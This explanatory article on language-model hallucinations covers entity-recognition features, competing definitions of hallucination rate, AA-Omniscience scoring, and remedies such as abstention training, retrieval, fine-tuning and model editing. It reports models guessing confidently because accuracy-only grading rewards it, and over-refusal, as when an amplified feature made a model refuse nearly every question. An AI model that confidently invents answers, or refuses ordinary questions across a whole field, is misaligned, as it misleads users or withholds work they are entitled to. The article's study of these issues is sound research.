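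Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others on unknown ones. For example, one unknown-entity feature responded to the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine", and one known-entity feature responded to "Yellow Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly every question. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it invented facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature appears to work partly by reducing how much later stages of the model use the name, which makes facts about the entity harder to retrieve.

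These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause than a text search does, because the researchers changed the signal and observed the effect. But the signal concerns whether the model recognizes a name. It might help flag *Dunmore Mills*, although nobody seems to have tested it on invented court cases. It probably wouldn't flag the answer "yes", because Chevron is a familiar name. The unknown-entity features were more active on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, but those songs had new names, whereas Chevron kept its name when the law changed.

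Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature linked to uncertainty, which separated upcoming errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This is useful but far from reliable, and it doesn't identify the kind of error. Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their three models to distinguish correct answers, errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge. Accuracy was 60% to 70% with the prompts that contained wrong answers and about 50% with the milder ones, compared with 33% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a developer to compare large groups of errors, but not to rely on the label for any one error.

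### What open and closed models allow

The tests are more useful together, because different causes should produce different patterns of results. The table shows what we might expect if a model had answered "yes" to the lawyer. These are predictions from the evidence above, and no experiment has run all the tests on this question.

| Possible cause | With "as of December 2026" | With *Loper Bright* supplied | Repeated attempts | Ruling in the training text |
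|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned of the ruling | "yes", or a guess | "no" | mostly "yes" | usually absent |
| Learned of it but didn't recall it | often "no" | "no" | mostly "yes" | present |
| Guessed | either | "no" | mixed | either |
| Followed an old page from a search | often "yes" | depends on which page prevails | "yes" whenever that page appears | either |

Outsiders can run every test on a closed model, such as GPT-5, except the search of the training text. They can often show that the model has learned a fact, because a single prompt that gets a specific, hard-to-guess detail from it is good evidence. It is much harder to show that the model hasn't learned a fact, since another prompt might succeed where the earlier ones failed.

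The cause of a wrong answer is usually hard to identify, but outdated answers are the main exception. A model can't have learned in training about an event that happened after its training data end, and *Loper Bright* has an exact date that is easy to compare with the cutoff. Developers usually publish a cutoff, although it may not match the period the model knows best. An obscure drug interaction has no such date, so if a closed model gets one wrong, outsiders may never find out whether the training data omitted it or the model failed to recall it.

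Models with open weights but private data, such as Llama and Gemma, also let researchers measure and alter internal signals. This helps show whether a model recognizes a name, but not what the training text contained.

Researchers can check whether the ruling was in the training data only if that data is open, as it is for OLMo. If a thorough search doesn't find the ruling, they can be fairly confident that the model never had the chance to learn it. If the search finds both the ruling and thousands of older opinions, the older opinions probably caused the model to answer "yes", but proving that would require retraining.

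Findings from an open model may not apply to a closed one. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. Changing the prompts caused each model to get some of these questions wrong, but the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 10% to 36%. Two models can therefore give the lawyer the same wrong answer for different reasons, so each would need its own diagnosis.

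## How the definition changes scores and remedies

Suppose two language models take the same test of 100 factual questions. Model A gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Model B gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the remaining 30. Six of those guesses are right, so it gets 56 right and 44 wrong in total.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 50% | 56% |
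| Wrong answers among all questions | 20% | 44% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 28.6% | 44% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 40% | 100% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 30 | 12 |

Researchers have used all three error percentages as hallucination rates. Li and colleagues counted bad answers as a share of all answers, HalluLens divides by the number of questions a model attempts, and the benchmark AA-Omniscience divides by the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly.

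The share of all questions indicates how many false answers to expect, and the share of attempts indicates how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. The last rate, which is the least intuitive, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Model B's 100% means that it never abstains, not that it is always wrong.

The definition also affects which wrong answers count as hallucinations. Suppose eight of Model A's 20 wrong answers were correct when its training data ended. Huang and colleagues would count all 20 as hallucinations, but Bang and colleagues would count only 12, because the other eight agree with the training data. Model A's hallucination rate could be as low as 12% or as high as 40%, depending on the definition and the denominator.

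### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Model B looks better than Model A on accuracy alone, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading on accuracy alone is a large part of why hallucinations persist after post-training. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

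They also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues give a real example of the contrast between Models A and B from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

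| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, so an accuracy score alone can hide a large difference in errors. The comparison is weaker evidence that grading *caused* o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

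As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and to expect a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Abstaining would still score zero. Answering is then worthwhile only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The first version of the paper prints 2 for a target of 0.75, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two-thirds.

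| Target | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −10 | −76 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | −340 |

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the same as setting the target to zero. A fifth of Model B's guesses are right, so it leads only when the target is below 0.2.

At a target of 0.75, even Model A does worse than a model that refuses every question, but its instructions didn't mention the target. Suppose its confidence was about 90% on 40 of its answers, of which 36 were right, and below 50% on the other 30, of which 14 were right. With the target in its instructions, it could have given only the first 40 answers and scored 36 − (3 × 4) = 24. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the target stated, so that the test measures whether a model can adjust its caution instead of mostly rewarding whichever model already happens to have the right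 level.

The idea is familiar from exams. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues' more original suggestion is to add confidence targets to the benchmarks developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests have little effect when hundreds of benchmarks reward guessing.

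One penalty can't suit every error, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong release date for a film. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would depend on the application and the users, and that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedging and the seriousness of errors.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

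Software based on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the software narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also test the questions on leading models to make sure the final set is hard enough.

The models are tested without access to search or documents. Their instructions state that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't set a numerical target. Another language model grades the replies. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. When the answer is a name, a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names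 also counts as not attempted, so a hedged guess isn't a hallucination under this grading.

If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, the three main scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The index is the net score, and its one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to half a point, corresponding to a target of one-third.

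Jackson and colleagues judge answers against authoritative sources and contrast this with HalluLens, which judges them against the input and training data. By their measure, an outdated answer is a hallucination like any other wrong answer. But the benchmark has few questions that could reveal one. Fewer than 2% depend on information that first became public in 2025, and many specify a year or version number, so their answers don't change. The benchmark tests specialist knowledge much more than whether that knowledge is current.

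The next table shows results from the original version, in percent. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and ignore partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |
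| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's. Haiku abstained far more, so it gave fewer false answers in total, but the answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's, and a user had no more reason to trust them. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score, 4.8, although two of the other models answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month with 13 points, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's.

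### Different leaders in different fields

No model led in all six fields of the original test. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These results are a reason to test a model in the field where people will use it. They don't show whether law is harder for models than medicine, because Jackson and colleagues scale the published scores within each field, from the worst model to the best. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the comparison, because only 600 of the questions are public, too few for reliable results by field.

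Because the index combines accuracy and hallucination rates, the differences also don't show whether a model leads in law because it knows more law or because it is better at judging when to abstain on legal questions. Separate rates for each field would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Version 1.1 and its two leaders

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions. Most models now score lower even though they haven't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

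If we removed 20 easy questions that Model A answered correctly, it would have 30 right answers out of 80. Its accuracy would fall from 50% to 37.5% and its net score from 30 to 12.5. Its hallucination rate would stay at 40%, because right answers aren't part of that calculation.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting ranks first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

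Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 21% that it got wrong, so it must be about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The model with the most knowledge therefore lacked the right answer to only about a fifth of the questions, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of those.

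The 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Carbon didn't answer correctly. Voss misreads it as a share of all factual questions. He also reports that it was the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. If Carbon was that accurate, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Fable leads when a wrong answer cancels out one right answer. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.9, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon at least 24. This comparison isn't fair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the instructions had included that target. But it shows why a hospital and a quiz team could reasonably choose different models.

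LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a low rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas one with a little has to work out which of its answers are likely to be correct.

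Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its general ranking of models, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from one, a weight of 5%. Model A would earn 8 points from these and Model B 5.6, so Model B's guessing would lower its rank. This is much like what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a mainstream ranking that doesn't reward guessing. Under these weights, though, a model that refused every question would still earn 5 points.

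The same company uses "hallucination" differently in its version of a benchmark for legal work. Judges check each document a model produces against the task's source documents, and a serious hallucination cancels all credit. A true statement from outside those sources could presumably count as a hallucination there, but AA-Omniscience would mark it correct.

### What a remedy does to the score

Developers could train models to abstain when they would otherwise invent something, use retrieval for outdated facts, and add specialist text for specialist fields. Each remedy affects more than one problem, and the scores don't all reflect the effects in the same way. The table shows what happens if a developer changes ten of Model A's answers.

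| Change | Accuracy | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.6% | 40% | 30 |
| Ten wrong answers become "I don't know" | 50% | 16.7% | 20% | 40 |
| Ten wrong answers become right | 60% | 14.3% | 25% | 50 |
| Ten abstentions become right answers | 60% | 25% | 50% | 40 |

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate improves more when a model abstains on ten questions it used to get wrong than when it learns to answer them correctly. If the model instead learns ten facts it used to abstain on, the rate gets worse, even though the number of wrong answers stays the same. A developer who cared only about this rate would therefore train the model to abstain without adding to its knowledge, while one who cared only about accuracy would add knowledge and let the model guess.

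Under Bang and colleagues' definition, correcting ten outdated answers wouldn't reduce the number of hallucinations at all.

### Training models to abstain

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, compares a model's answers to training questions with the correct ones. It then trains the model to add that it is sure when its own answer had been right, and unsure when it had been wrong. This teaches the model to signal when it probably lacks a fact, without teaching it any new ones.

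Training a model to say "I don't know" works better for made-up answers about unfamiliar subjects than for outdated answers, which models often give confidently. For facts that change, training a model to give the date of its information would probably help more, because saying "I don't know" would discard an answer that may still be correct.

Model A abstains more often than Model B, so it gives 24 fewer wrong answers but also six fewer right ones. That tradeoff is good for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for someone who is brainstorming and will check everything anyway. A model that has learned to abstain on a whole field, rather than only on the questions it would get wrong, is no use to a specialist in that field.

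Other kinds of training can undo the benefit. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers questions a model shouldn't answer outright, such as those with false premises or missing information. They found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields such training focuses on. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because developers usually train reasoning on problems where only a right answer earns a reward.

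### Retrieval and the law

Retrieval should help with both outdated and specialist questions, and on HalluHard it cut the hallucination rate sharply in medicine and research. Law is a harder test. By 2024, legal publishers were selling research tools that search a case database before answering, and some had advertised that these tools avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. They wrote the questions by hand, registered them before the test, and reviewed the answers themselves.

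The study counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. This definition covers failures of factuality and faithfulness, which makes sense for lawyers because they need both the rule and a citation that supports it.

The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less than GPT-4 did. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. But one of those two, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. More than 40% of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool. The choice of denominator again determines whether one product looks nearly twice as good as the other or about the same. The publishers have since updated their tools, so these figures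 are weak evidence about the current versions.

One of the errors was both outdated and specialist. LexisNexis's tool described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from the 1992 case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Legal databases keep overruled decisions, and a search for abortion cases will find many opinions that apply the old test. Retrieval can prevent outdated answers, but it can also cause them if the software doesn't check whether each case is still good law.

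### When retrieval makes things worse

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly meant Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing relevant. Specialist fields are full of such abbreviations, so retrieval doesn't entirely replace specialist training.

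Retrieval can supply missing knowledge, but it can also make models abstain less often and bring back the guessing that abstention training was meant to stop. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues compared how models answered with no documents and with documents that contained too little information to answer the question. Gemma, a small Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of the questions without documents and 66.1% with the inadequate ones. The documents seem to have made the model more confident without giving it the facts. Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to find a good answer.

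The documents may also contradict what the model has learned. For *ClashEval* (2024), Wu and colleagues put wrong answers into documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, then gave the documents to six models that had answered correctly without them. The models switched to the wrong answers more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered figure was very implausible, and more likely when they had been less confident in their original answers.

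This makes retrieval riskiest on obscure subjects, where people need it most. A model that learned little about an obscure drug in training has no strong answer of its own, so it is likely to repeat whatever dose the page gives. Developers could train the model to rely more on what it has learned, but then it would be more likely to repeat an old tax rate when the page gives the new one. Training it to follow documents more closely improves faithfulness, corrects outdated answers when the page is current, and produces more false answers when the page is wrong.

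Tests by Jiang and colleagues in 2025 and Hu and colleagues in 2026 showed that old or conflicting pages still mislead models. Always trusting the document would have failed in some cases, as would always trusting the model. The model therefore has to judge which source is more likely to be current and reliable, and for a specialist question that may take specialist knowledge.

### Adding facts by further training

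Another approach is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm, for instance, might fine-tune a model on recent rulings. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the examples contain facts the model doesn't already know.

One study sorted short factual questions by whether a version of Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Kalai and colleagues summarize the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise.

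Stopping training early avoided much of the damage. But by then the model had learned few of the new facts, so early stopping is of little use to a developer who wants to add them.

There are at least two possible explanations. Training a model to state facts it can't derive from its weights may teach it to answer without a basis more generally. Or the new facts may interfere with the old ones, so that the model partly forgets what it knew. If the first explanation is right, it would make sense to mix in examples where the right response is "I don't know". Repeating old facts during training would make more sense if the problem is interference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a "forgetting law", which suggests that interference is at least part of the answer.

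Gekhman and colleagues trained on isolated questions and answers, which are a poor way to teach a model facts. In pretraining data, an important fact usually appears in many different passages. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found that models learned new facts better when the training text stated each one in several ways, although retrieval still worked better than fine-tuning. The danger is probably greatest for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand short examples, and smaller for a developer who adds a year of new text to pretraining.

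The law firm could easily miss the side effect if it tested its model only on the new rulings, because it would see fewer outdated answers and conclude that the training had worked. It would need to retest the model on older questions to find out whether it had started to get those wrong.

Training on specialist text can also make outdated answers more common. Suppose a developer adds forty years of court opinions to a model's training data to improve its knowledge of administrative law. Most of those opinions would predate the end of Chevron deference, so the model's knowledge of the field would grow, but it would probably give the old rule as current law more often. Adding dates to the text or giving recent opinions more weight might reduce this effect.

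### Editing a stored fact

Developers can also try to change a single fact in a model's weights without retraining the model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method for this called ROME. They first looked for the layers that mattered most when a model recalled a fact about a subject. They then treated the weights in one of those layers as a kind of lookup table that pairs subjects with information about them, and calculated a small change that would pair a subject with new information. In one demonstration, they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

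Editing a model to update an outdated fact, such as who runs a company, should also change its answers to related questions. When the company gets a new chief executive, the model should change its answers about who used to run the company and which university the current chief executive attended. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods on thousands of such connected questions and found that the methods often failed to update the related answers. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

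Legal changes are especially hard to edit into a model. A developer could make a model answer "no" when someone asks whether courts must still defer to agencies. The edit would also have to include what judges should do instead, and that earlier decisions based on Chevron still stand. Changing only that one answer could leave the model with two inconsistent accounts of the law, and which one it used might depend on how a lawyer phrased the question.

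To fix an error by editing a model, a developer must already know both the error and its correction. Editing is therefore a poor remedy for gaps in a model's knowledge of rare specialist facts, which are too numerous to list. It also does not teach a model to abstain.

Under the definition based on training data, correcting an outdated answer by editing the model can also create a hallucination. Suppose a developer edits a model to name a chief executive appointed after its knowledge cutoff. The model now answers correctly, but nothing in its training data supports the answer. Unless the judge treats the edit as training data, Bang and colleagues' rule would make the correct answer an extrinsic hallucination, even though the outdated name was not a hallucination.
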